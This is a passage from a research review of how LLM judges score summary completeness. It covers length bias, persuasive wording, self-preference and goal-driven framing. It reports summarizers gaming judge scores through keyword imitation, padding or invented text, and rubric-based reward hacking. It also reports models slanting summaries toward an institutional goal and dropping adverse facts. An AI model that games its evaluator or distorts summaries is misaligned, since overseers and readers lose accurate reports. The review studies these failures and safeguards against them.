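The researchers suggest checking each section separately. An allergy, for example, would have to appear in the allergy list, rather than anywhere in the note. They have not tested this method. It would require deciding where each fact belongs as well as how much it matters, and it would not apply to a summary without sections.

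### Changing the source instead of reading the summary

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) check whether a summary contains a fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring how much less likely the summary becomes. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools performed well" might become "nearly two thirds". A model calculates the probability of the summary's words given each version of the source, so they don't need to ask a judge whether the fact is there.

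Drop in support = average log-probability of the summary's words with the original source − the same average with the altered source

If the summary mentions the three quarters, it should fit the altered source much less well than the original. If it leaves the figure out, the change should make little difference.

The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, where one summary in each pair lacked a chosen fact. With one replacement for each fact, AUC ranged from 0.713 to 0.779 across four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Averaging over up to three replacements raised the range to 0.764 to 0.825. Part of that gain may have come about because the single replacements were poorly chosen. In another test with one of the models, choosing the single replacement at random gave an average AUC of 0.809, compared with 0.779 for the single replacement in the main results and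 0.825 for all the replacements.

Several controls show that the method responds to the chosen fact. Using changes meant for other facts reduced AUC to at most 0.553, and deleting unrelated text gave results near 0.5. Deleting the fact from the source worked about as well as replacing it.

As a paraphrase control, Karkehabadi and colleagues reworded each fact without changing its meaning, measured how much support dropped, and subtracted that drop from the original result. AUC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624. Much of the method's success therefore seems to come from wording that the summary shares with the source, although subtracting one noisy measurement from another could also lower the score. The method might treat a fact as missing when the summary states it in different words.

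The best competing method, a simple fact-by-fact check in which a small model decided whether the summary implied the fact, reached an AUC of 0.640. None of the competing methods used a frontier model, so the comparison doesn't show that changing the source works better than asking a strong judge. Changing the source also requires someone to supply the fact to test, so it could replace the checking step but not the work of listing and grading facts.

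### A result that seems to point the other way

Dejl and colleagues compared three ways of finding missing information and reported that the simplest, which they call end-to-end, was surprisingly effective. This could be evidence that asking a judge directly works better than breaking the task into facts.

The end-to-end method requires the judge to list the covered and missing facts, so it isn't open scoring and is closer to GEPA's prompt than to a judge that gives one number. The study didn't test open scoring. It compared listing and checking facts in one call with doing so in several.

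The two multi-step methods also differ from Fox and colleagues' clinical pipeline, which looks for each fact in the whole note. One splits the sources and the answer into single statements and checks, pair by pair, whether one statement implies the other. The researchers think this method probably did worst because it loses the surrounding context. The other writes questions about the texts, answers them from each text separately and compares the answers.

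The material also differed. The examples came from a collection in which two short Wikipedia passages disagree about the answer to a question. In a manual check of 50 examples, the end-to-end method's output was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 66% for the question-based method and 48% for the statement-based one. In one example, the passages conflict about whether Microsoft Office 2013 runs on Windows Server 2022, and the answer reports only one side. The judge has to find the missing side among a handful of facts, and the question makes clear what is relevant. This is much easier than finding one missing allergy among 38 facts.

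The standard of "fully correct" also penalizes longer procedures. A method that found the missing information still failed if it listed the same fact twice or included one irrelevant detail. The 88% and 66% came from different models, because Dejl and colleagues used the best-performing model for each method.

On the second collection, which had longer texts, the question-based method did significantly better with three of five models, while the end-to-end method did so with only one. In the examples the researchers examined, the end-to-end judge sometimes failed to match statements that meant the same thing but used different words. The question-based method was also less sensitive to the choice of model. Its average results across the two collections had a standard deviation of 0.009 between models, compared with 0.044 for the end-to-end method.

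The two studies are compatible. A single call can work well when the source is short and the question defines what matters, especially if the judge has to write out the missing facts. On longer material, splitting the check into separate steps makes the results depend less on the model, but each step can add errors. In the question-based method, most errors came from writing and filtering the questions, which dropped relevant facts before the judge could check them.

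## How summary length affects completeness scores

A longer summary usually contains more of its source, so it should usually get a higher completeness score. If a judge gives a 300-word summary 9 out of 10 and a 100-word summary of the same reports 6, the longer one may simply include more key facts. The difference is evidence of bias only if both summaries convey the same facts.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization* (2025), a language model's overall ratings of summaries rose with length and were highest at 150 tokens, the longest setting mentioned. An automatic measure of factual consistency was highest at 50 tokens. The longer summaries probably contained more of the source, so these ratings can't show whether the judge rewarded content or length.

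### Separating length from content

Researchers can remove the confound by comparing summaries of equal length. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) kept only human-written summaries of 95 to 105 words and told models to write 100-word summaries. If a judge still prefers one summary, length can't be the reason. But this doesn't show how the judge would treat summaries of different lengths.

Researchers can also pad a summary without adding facts. Its completeness stays the same, so its score should too. If the score changes, the judge may be reacting to faults in the padding, such as repeated paragraphs or chatty filler, rather than to the extra length.

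If human scores are available, researchers can calculate the judge's error for each summary and test whether it rises with length, without altering the summaries.

Judge's error = judge's score − human score

Comparing a judge's scores with human scores can show whether the judge favors long summaries. Suppose people score a short summary 0.5 and a long one 0.8. A judge that gives them 0.6 and 0.9 overrates both equally, while one that gives them 0.5 and 0.95 overrates only the long one. This comparison assumes that length doesn't bias the human scores, which is more plausible when people check individual facts than when they give an overall impression.

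### Early studies disagreed

Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, tested 20 automatic evaluators on summaries of news articles. The evaluators scored each summary by the probability a language model assigned to its words, given the source or a reference summary, rather than by prompting a model for a judgment. Two families of evaluators, BARTScore and GPTScore, tended to score longer summaries higher. Evaluators based on another model, T5, and those trained on a collection of one-sentence summaries tended to score shorter summaries higher.

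The study measured the correlation between length and score without holding content fixed, so a preference for longer summaries could be partly justified, since they may cover more of the source. But the evaluators scored the same summaries, and some favored longer ones while others favored shorter ones, so content can't explain all of their preferences.

Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) held content fixed in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*. Their dataset, DiverseSumm, contains 245 news stories with ten articles each. They lengthened summaries by repeating the whole text, then asked GPT-4 to judge the original and repeated versions for coverage. When GPT-4 scored them separately on a five-point scale, the original scored higher in 53.5% of cases and the repeated version in 16.3%. The researchers had expected GPT-4 to favor the longer version.

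When GPT-4 instead saw both versions and compared them, it preferred the original in 1.1% of cases and the longer version in 0.8%. A judge that sees both can easily recognize that the longer one repeats the original, so this near-perfect result may not carry over to subtler padding. GPT-4 was also inconsistent when it compared different models' summaries for coverage, reaching the same verdict in both orders only 60% of the time. Separate five-point ratings showed the larger length effect, but Huang and colleagues recommended them for coverage because they correlated best with human judgments (0.37, against 0.32 for comparisons in both orders).

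### Summary of a Haystack

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) compared the judge's error with length. They generated collections of about 100 documents and planted specific facts, called insights, each in several documents. A model then summarized the insights relevant to a question as bullet points. The judge gave each insight 100 points if a bullet covered it fully, 50 if partly and 0 if not at all. The coverage score was the average across insights.

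Two professional annotators scored 200 of these summaries in the same way. The table compares their scores with those of three judges. Length here means words per bullet.

| Judge | Average overstatement of coverage | Correlation of length with score | Correlation of length with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 points | −0.12 | 0.02 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.7 points | −0.17 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.9 points | −0.18 | −0.08 |

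The researchers conclude that the judges overstate coverage by roughly 5 points but have no length bias under this protocol. Longer bullets went with lower judge scores in the middle column, but some of the best summarizers wrote short bullets, and the relation almost disappeared once the researchers subtracted the human scores.

The protocol kept summary lengths fairly similar. The researchers told each model how many bullets to write, and the models' averages ranged from 26 to 38 words per bullet. They acknowledge that longer bullets may earn higher coverage, and they did not test summaries of unrestricted length.

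The overstatement also varied by summarizer. GPT-4o overstated the coverage of GPT-3.5's summaries by about 1 point and of its own by 10, although the other two judges overstated the coverage of GPT-4o's summaries by just as much. Subtracting 5 points from every score would therefore not make the comparison fair.

### What longer answers gain

To explain why judges prefer longer chatbot answers, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) propose in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that a judge's view of an answer's quality depends on the answer's desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which usually grows with length. They estimate information mass with conditional entropy, a measure of how unpredictable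 the answer is given the question.

In one set of tests, GPT-4 compared variants of its own answers with standard ones. Answers repeated three times won less than half of the comparisons, and answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But detailed answers beat standard ones, and standard ones beat concise ones. Length therefore seems to help mainly when it adds information.

Hu and colleagues then matched lengths by comparing each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word band. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each kind of answer won, as judged by GPT-4 and by people. The "enhanced" answers came from a prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical responses.

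| Answers | GPT-4, lengths unmatched | People, lengths unmatched | GPT-4, lengths matched | People, lengths matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Enhanced | 70.2 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

Matching the answers' lengths reduced the average gap between GPT-4 and people from 4.3 points to about 1. It also changed the human results by a similar amount, so people shared most of GPT-4's preference for longer answers. In the unmatched comparison, GPT-4 rated all three kinds of answer more favorably than people did, and the difference was largest for the concise ones, so its error did not grow with length.

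The researchers criticize an alternative method, which statistically corrects win rates for length after the judging, because its results differed from human preferences by up to 24 points. But length had already influenced those preferences. Compared with the length-matched human results, the method's results differ by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.

The amount of information in a summary is a poor measure of its completeness. Irrelevant details add information without adding key facts, so a judge that gives higher scores for any added information will overrate summaries with many minor details.

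### Tests on newer models

Few tests published in 2025 or 2026 vary a summary's length while holding its content fixed. The closest evidence comes from judges that choose the better of two answers to a question.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but contained no new facts. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Another 25 pairs each contained a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length.

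| Judge | Preference for the padded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges preferred the full answer to the shortened one in at least 88% of cases. A judge that always chose the longer text would also pass that test, so this result can only be interpreted alongside the padded pairs. A missing 60% of an answer is much easier to notice than a single missing fact. The sample was small, and Claude's score reflects a net difference of only six pairs. None of the strategies Soumik tried reduced the length preference consistently across models.

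Stronger models have since replaced these judges, and the newer ones tend to penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took pairs of correct answers to 500 maths and science questions, where one answer was clearer than the other, and had a model pad the clearer one with redundant phrases. All five judges penalised the padded answer often enough to meet the researchers' threshold for bias, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, rewarded padding.

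An earlier benchmark padded only the worse answer, so a judge biased against padding still picks the better answer and appears unbiased.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar change in reward models, which score answers to guide another model's training. On school maths problems, an older reward model chose the correct answer 83.7% of the time when it was the wordy one, but only 49.5% when it was the concise one. All four newer models did better when the correct answer was concise. One scored 81.2% with concise correct answers and 56.2% with wordy ones.

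Padding removes no facts from a summary, so it should not lower a completeness score, although it can reasonably lower a score for general quality because a wordy answer takes longer to read. Lukassen and colleagues asked their judges about helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other general qualities, so it remains unclear whether the same models would give a padded summary a lower completeness score.

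Length can also affect how often a judge is right. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared the accuracy of four recent models on shorter and longer texts from six datasets. Accuracy generally fell as texts got longer on three datasets. On another, it was highest for texts of moderate length, so longer texts were not always harder to judge.

### How the scoring method changes the effect of length

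In open scoring, length can influence the judge's overall impression of a summary. Supplying reference facts may not prevent this. In the DiverseSumm study, GPT-4's coverage prompts seem to have included the reference questions and answers, but its scores changed when the summary appeared twice.

Pairwise comparison makes obvious repetition easy to spot, but the 2026 results show that it doesn't remove the effect of subtler padding. Pairwise comparison also can't separate completeness from wordiness unless the prompt limits the comparison to completeness.

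Fact-by-fact checking should be the least sensitive to padding, because repeating or rewording a sentence doesn't add a key fact. Its weak point is false matches. Suppose a judge has a 1% chance of mistaking any given sentence in a summary for a statement of a missing fact. If these errors are independent, the judge will wrongly credit the missing fact about 5% of the time in a five-sentence summary and 26% of the time in a 30-sentence one. Laban and colleagues found no such pattern, but their summaries varied too little in length to rule it out.

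### Length limits and conciseness scores

Even a perfect judge of completeness gives higher scores to summaries that include more of the source reports. If an analyst chooses between summarizers by completeness alone, a summarizer that copies the reports in full will get the highest possible score.

A second score can penalize irrelevant content. *TracSum* (2025), a benchmark of medical summaries, measures both the share of reference claims that a summary covers and the share of the summary's claims that the reference supports. Suppose the intelligence reports contain 200 facts, ten of them key, and a 150-word summary includes eight of the key facts and two minor ones. The table shows how completeness and precision (the share of a summary's facts that are key) change as the summary gets longer.

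| Version | Words | Completeness | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 150 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Whole text repeated | 300 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Twenty minor facts added | 450 | 8/10 = 0.80 | 8/30 = 0.27 |
| All the reports copied | 6,000 | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/200 = 0.05 |

Precision reveals the added minor facts and the copied reports but not the repetition. A word limit catches all three but doesn't show whether the words were used well, so the two checks work best together. The limit should reflect how much the analyst has time to read, and it must leave enough room for the critical facts.

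For ordinary summarizers, the second score may not change the ranking much. *ARC* (2025) calculated both scores for 100 legal summaries of varied lengths and found that models that did well on one generally did well on the other. The second score matters more once developers tune a summarizer to raise its completeness score.

Some metrics combine completeness and conciseness in one score. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025), for example, proposes one that compares the summary directly with the source and explicitly rewards conciseness. Such a score is convenient for ranking summaries, but an analyst can't tell from it whether a summary lost points for being wordy or for leaving out an event such as a border crossing.

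### Long sources

Source length can also affect completeness scores. *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human ratings of summaries across seven datasets, with sources of up to 27,000 words. The model judges read the source and the summary and rated coverage from 1 to 5. They matched human ratings much better than word-overlap measures did, especially on writing quality. But the datasets also differ in subject and style, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of source length on a judge.

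Longer sources may lead to worse summaries. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians rated 779 AI-written summaries of patients' notes. Their thoroughness ratings fell as the notes got longer (a correlation of −0.31), while the summaries grew only slightly. A judge that gives lower completeness scores on long sources may therefore be right. To isolate the effect of source length on the judge, researchers could add irrelevant material to the source while keeping the summary and key facts the same.

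## How persuasive wording and selective framing affect judges

A writer can make a summary more appealing to a judge without adding any content. Summary A from the earlier example keeps eight of the ten facts in the intelligence reports but omits the planned border crossing. Adding a sentence that says senior analysts approved the summary would leave its completeness at 8/10. Framing changes how a summary presents its facts. For example, a summary could mention the crossing in its last line, as a minor point after several reassuring ones. The reader might miss the danger even though the summary includes the fact. Selection means choosing which facts to include, so leaving out the crossing because it is unwelcome does make the summary less complete.

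Wording and framing could still hide an omission. If a claim of authority raises Summary A's score, it offsets the points the summary should lose for leaving out the crossing. Framing can also omit a fact by softening it too much. A summary that says the unit "may move later this week" no longer reports the crossing.

### Persuasive wording in wrong solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges give higher scores to text that contains arguments for its own quality. They took up to 100 questions from each of six math benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors. Fourteen judge models scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive sentences. These sentences used seven kinds of appeal, based on logic, emotion or credibility, and did not correct the errors.

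Every judge gave higher scores in some conditions, but the effect was usually small. In the detailed results for four judges, the largest rise was 8.0%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average on one benchmark went from 3.88 to 4.19. Where scores rose, the average rise for each kind of appeal was between 0.9% and 3.6%. GPT-4o's average score fell in 28 of the 42 combinations of appeal and benchmark, and across all 42 it fell by a mean of about 0.7%.

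Even without any persuasion, these four judges gave the wrong solutions average scores of 2.6 to 4.4 out of 5, depending on the judge and benchmark. Some partial credit may be fair, but this leniency was a bigger problem than the persuasion.

The researchers also had one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, compare pairs of solutions. Adding a persuasive appeal to one solution raised its share of wins from 36% to at most 42%, mostly by turning ties into wins. Telling the judge to ignore persuasion helped against some appeals but not others, and asking it to reason before scoring tended to increase the effect.

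These experiments test whether judges recognize wrong mathematics, not whether they notice missing content. The result would apply to completeness only if judges treated a summary's claims about itself as evidence of what it contains, and if the scoring left room for a general impression, as open scoring does. Even a small effect could be enough to offset an omission, because Fox and colleagues found that judges often deduct little or nothing for one. However, a judge of summaries can check the source, while the math judges had to work out the right answer themselves.

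Subtler wording can also affect judges. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that model reviewers preferred research papers rewritten in more confident language with the same scientific content, and that the rewriting often reversed the decision to accept or reject. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested judges on questions about images and found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion. Summaries are more likely to contain confident language and plausible explanations than open appeals to the judge.

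### Writing quality and coverage scores

The closest test of how wording affects a coverage score used bad writing instead of persuasive writing. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of changes to 1,000 texts, 400 of them summaries, and asked GPT-3.5 to score them on several qualities, including informativeness. A missing sentence should lower the informativeness score, but a spelling mistake should not. Deleting a sentence lowered it by 0.11 points on a five-point scale, while misspellings lowered it by 0.61.

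GPT-4 was better than the other model tested at noticing changes that should affect a score, but worse at ignoring changes that should not. Telling the models to consider only the stated quality improved their results slightly and inconsistently. Much stronger models have since replaced both. Some of the deleted sentences may have been unimportant. The original texts already scored close to the maximum of 5, so the study can't show whether polished or persuasive writing would raise a score.

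No published study appears to have tested whether praise, claims of authority or softened language changes a summary's completeness score. An experiment would need plain and persuasive versions of each summary, both with and without a critical fact, for four versions in total. If persuasive wording narrowed the score gap between the complete and incomplete versions, it would be helping to hide the omission.

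People would have to confirm that the rewording kept the content the same. In one such check, from *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 250 texts with versions rewritten to change their sentiment. They gave the rewritten texts an average of 3.01 for completeness, on a scale where 3 meant equivalent.

### How an institutional goal changes a summary

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured framing and selection in the summaries that models write. Each of their 160 scenarios gives a model six facts about a decision, three favorable and three adverse, such as the benefits and costs of an insurance plan. The model summarizes the facts twice, first with instructions to write a concise summary to support the decision, and then with the same instructions plus a role in an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrollment. The facts and their order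 stay the same, and the model is never instructed to mislead anyone.

The researchers compared the two summaries on five measures. Selection, for example, is the share of favorable facts included minus the share of adverse facts. Framing is the average of a judge's scores for each statement of a fact: 1 if its wording favors the goal, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it works against the goal. The table gives the mean change across 12 model configurations when the model had a goal.

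| Measure | Meaning of a positive change | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Favorable facts are covered more fully than adverse ones | 0.006 |
| Emphasis | Favorable facts take up more of the text | 0.056 |
| Ordering | Favorable facts come earlier | 0.106 |
| Specificity | More of the source's numbers are missing | 0.016 |
| Framing | The wording favors the goal more | 0.202 |

All 12 configurations shifted their framing significantly toward the goal, and 11 also shifted their ordering significantly toward it. One summary described an annual limit of $8,900 on a family's costs as "just $8,900". A framing change of 0.2 is equivalent to one statement in five moving up a step, from unfavorable to neutral or from neutral to favorable.

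The models rarely left facts out, but they omitted more adverse facts with a goal than without one. The number of missing adverse facts rose from 23 to 85 out of 5,760, lowering the inclusion rate from 99.60% to 98.52%. The share of summaries with all six facts fell from 96.8% to 92.9%. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest drop in adverse facts included, from 99.17% to 95.83%.

These low omission rates probably don't apply to ordinary summaries. Six facts of about ten words each fit easily into a short summary, so the models had little need to drop any. When a model has to reduce 200 facts to ten, an institutional goal has much more room to influence the selection.

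The framing judge was Qwen3 8B, a small model. The researchers checked 100 of its ratings by hand, with roughly equal numbers of each score, and agreed with 79 (kappa 0.685). Only three of the 21 disagreements were between a favorable and an unfavorable rating, but in 16 of the 21, the judge rated the wording more favorable to the goal than the researchers did. This tendency should largely cancel out when the same judge scores both summaries. A larger judge from another model family measured even bigger framing shifts in the outputs of the two models it checked.

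Two people also read 50 pairs of summaries without knowing which version had a goal. For each pair, they judged which summary, if either, gave a more favorable impression than the facts justified. They picked the version with a goal in 56% of their answers for the 25 pairs with the highest overall distortion scores, and in 14% for the 25 pairs with the lowest. This supports the measures at the extremes but is weaker evidence for pairs in between.

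JANUS shows that completeness scores can miss misleading framing, although it does not test completeness judges. A judge that counted the facts correctly would give an average completeness score of 99.5% to summaries written without a goal and 98.7% to those written with one, even though some of the second group would mislead readers. Giannouris and colleagues warn that coverage checks alone may not reveal this kind of distortion, so users also need a separate check on framing.

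Changing the summarizer's instructions can help too. When the researchers told two models to cover every fact without softening or exaggerating it, the framing shift fell from 0.185 to 0.065 for Qwen3 8B and from 0.234 to 0.087 for Llama 3.1 8B.

### Arguing with the judge

A person or model whose summary fails a check may dispute the verdict. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, studied when models give in to such challenges. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions, and the researchers then showed each one a conflicting answer from another model, with its reasoning. They presented the conflicting answer either as a user's reply in the same conversation or beside the original answer in a new request to judge which was more accurate.

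On average, models accepted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time in conversation and 43.6% of the time as judges. Accepting it was often correct, because about half of the original answers were wrong. But when the original answer was right, models abandoned it 45% of the time in conversation and 31% of the time as judges. GPT-4o mini was the exception, accepting the conflicting answer more often as a judge than in conversation. Models accepted a short, confident contradiction with no reasoning 84.5% of the time, more often than they accepted a full argument.

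If completeness judges behave the same way, a disputed omission should go to a new request that presents the source passage and the summary together, because continuing the argument in the original conversation would make it easier to talk the judge out of a correct finding. The experiment used questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show how often judges abandon correct findings about omissions.

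### Training a summarizer on a judge's score

A summarizer can learn to write what a judge rewards, even if nobody intends to mislead the judge. The result may be better summaries, higher scores for the same quality, or both.

Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) found in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* that training a model on LLM feedback improved its summaries. They had Llama 3 models score about 125,000 summaries, then trained Llama 3 8B to prefer the higher-scoring summary in each of many pairs. People checked 70 summaries from each version of the model against human-written key facts.

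| Version of Llama 3 8B | Completeness | Faithfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.636 | 0.902 | 0.784 |
| Trained on one overall score | 0.675 | 0.947 | 0.840 |
| Trained on fact-level and sentence-level scores | 0.697 | 0.980 | 0.959 |

(Llama 3 70B supplied the scores for both trained versions.)

The detailed scores, which covered completeness, faithfulness and conciseness, worked best. Training on completeness alone raised the automatic completeness score from 0.583 to 0.640 but slightly lowered faithfulness and conciseness. The researchers did not have people rate that version.

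This method trains on a fixed set of scored summaries, whereas in reinforcement learning the summarizer keeps producing new text to be scored, so it has more chances to find weaknesses in the judge. *Advancing Speech Summarization in Multi-modal LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem at an earlier stage of training, when a summarizer sometimes produced repetitive or invented text that its teacher model still scored highly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer raised a judge's score more easily by imitating certain keywords than by being more precise. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that learned to sound more decisive about moral questions without showing better judgment.

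Even a reliable judge can reward worse summaries if its criteria are incomplete. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models trained to satisfy checklists scored higher on them while the overall quality of their answers fell, because they got worse at things the checklists left out, such as precision and conciseness. A stronger checking model roughly halved the decline but did not stop it. A summarizer trained only to include key facts could likewise add padding or false details without losing points.

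Developers have tried several safeguards. *SUMONE* (2026) subtracts a length penalty from its reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly removes some criteria at each training step, so that a model can't rely on one trick. Using a different judge for the final evaluation may also expose tricks. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), tricks that a model learned against a small judge were less effective against Claude 4.5 Opus.

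Such training does not always produce obvious tricks. In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), two of the researchers read 200 summaries from their trained models and found no excessive repetition of the topic words that the training rewarded. No one appears to have tested whether a summarizer trained on completeness scores would learn wording that hides omissions.

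### Why a list made in advance should help

Checking a summary fact by fact should make the judge less susceptible to persuasive wording. The list of graded facts is set before the judge reads the summary, so the wording can't change which facts are on it or how much each one matters. A claim that analysts approved the summary also doesn't help the judge decide whether the summary mentions a listed fact, such as a border crossing.

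The summary's wording can still influence the judge, because the judge reads the summary when it looks for each fact. It might accept "may move later this week" as a mention of the crossing. Precise list entries reduce this risk. If the list specifies the crossing, the orders and the day, the softened sentence clearly doesn't match. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of research on judging with written criteria, notes that details unrelated to meaning, such as the order of the criteria, can still distort scores.

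No published experiment appears to have tested whether a list of facts made in advance protects a completeness judge from persuasive wording. The four-version experiment described above could test this if researchers ran it with both open scoring and fact-by-fact checking. If the list helps, persuasive wording should change the fact-by-fact verdicts less often than the open scores.

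## Whether judges favour summaries by themselves or similar models

People who use a model to write summaries often have the same model grade them. If the model overrates its own work, its summaries will seem more complete than they are. Researchers define self-preference as a judge's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output by others. This is hard to show, because a judge may rank its own summary first when that summary is in fact better. Early studies could not separate favoritism from correct judgment, and much of the later work tries to do so.

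### The link between recognition and preference

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 articles from each of two news collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then gave each model an article with two summaries, its own and one by another model or a person, and asked either which it preferred or which it had written. The score is the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over both orders of showing the two summaries, so 0.5 means no preference or no recognition.

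| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

GPT-4 clearly favoured its own summaries, GPT-3.5 did so on only one collection, and Llama 2 hardly did. Llama 2 mostly chose by position, since it switched its preference 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places. All three models favoured their own summaries most when the other summary was written by a person.

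The researchers suspected that models prefer their own summaries because they recognize them. To test this, they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 further on examples so that the models could pick out their own summaries. After GPT-3.5 trained on 500 CNN articles, its recognition score on other CNN articles rose from 0.48 to 0.96, and its preference for its own summaries from 0.43 to 0.97. Across the models trained this way, preference rose roughly in line with recognition.

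The training may instead have taught the models to give the same answer to both questions. Panickssery and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-3.5 to pick the summary with more vowels. On CNN articles, it scored 0.18 for recognition and 0.17 for preference. They treat this as support for their account because the two scores still moved together. But the scores would also match in a model that had learned to count vowels whenever it saw two summaries, or in one that had learned to look for its own writing whatever the question.

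A test that involved no training gives better evidence that authorship can matter. The researchers labeled each summary with its author's name, either correctly or with the names swapped. On XSUM, where summaries are one sentence long, GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with swapped ones, so it tended to choose whichever summary had its name on it. On CNN, where summaries run to several lines, swapping the names lowered the score only from 0.94 to 0.89. Hiding authors' names from a judge is therefore sensible, though it can't stop the judge from recognizing a style.

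### When a judge is right to prefer itself

GPT-4 was the strongest of the three models, so its summaries may have won because they were better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for quality. Their evidence of favoritism is indirect. When two models judged the same pairs, the scores they gave their own summaries added up to more than 1, so on some articles each model preferred its own. But two unbiased judges can also disagree about what makes a summary good.

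*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by using tasks with checkable answers. Eleven models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, then compared their answers with those of seven other models. More accurate models chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82), but they were also better at choosing the correct answer (0.71 to 0.90). On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen 2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer.

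That 97% partly reflects how rarely the model was wrong. If a model has the correct answer in 90 of 100 such comparisons and always chooses its own answer, 90% of its choices will be right even if it ignores the other answer. Cases where the judge was wrong and the other model was right are more revealing, and in those Qwen 2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% in general knowledge. Stronger models tended to do this more often than weaker ones, although they gave fewer wrong answers.

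Chen, Wei and colleagues expect the same pattern in subjective tasks, because the causes probably lie in the models rather than the type of question. They did not test this on summaries. Min and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between how well models summarized and how well they judged summaries. A good summarizer's preference for its own summaries may therefore be partly justified, but the correlation comes from only four models.

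### Comparing two inferior outputs

A judge that gets a question wrong will probably also struggle to judge other answers to it. It may choose its own wrong answer only because it can't tell which answer is right, in which case it would choose another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this in cases where the judge's output was worse than a competitor's. The study replaced the judge's output with another model's output that was also worse than the competitor's, then had the judge choose again.

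Self-preference = average of (probability that the judge picks its own inferior output over the better one − probability that it picks another model's inferior output over the same better one)

The table gives the probability that a judge picks its own summary over a competitor's, supposing that its summaries of all three documents are worse.

| Document | Judge's own summary | Another model's summary | Difference |
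|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The judge seems to have a bias of 0.50 if the second column of probabilities is ignored. Including that column reduces the bias to 0.05. The judge picks another model's inferior summaries almost as often as its own inferior ones, so it shows little favoritism even though it judges poorly.

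Roytburg and colleagues applied this correction to four earlier studies, including the two described above. Their main results cover 54 combinations of a judge and a dataset. The table groups these by task and shows the average reduction in measured bias. A reduction of more than 100% means that judges picked other models' inferior outputs more often than their own.

| Task | Combinations | Still significant | Average reduction |
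|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11 | 2 | 99% |
| General knowledge | 11 | 7 | 93% |
| Programming | 11 | 7 | 87% |
| Following instructions | 8 | 5 | 79% |
| Translation | 3 | 3 | 83% |
| Truthfulness | 3 | 3 | 68% |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 1 | 109% |
| News summaries | 4 | 0 | 143% |

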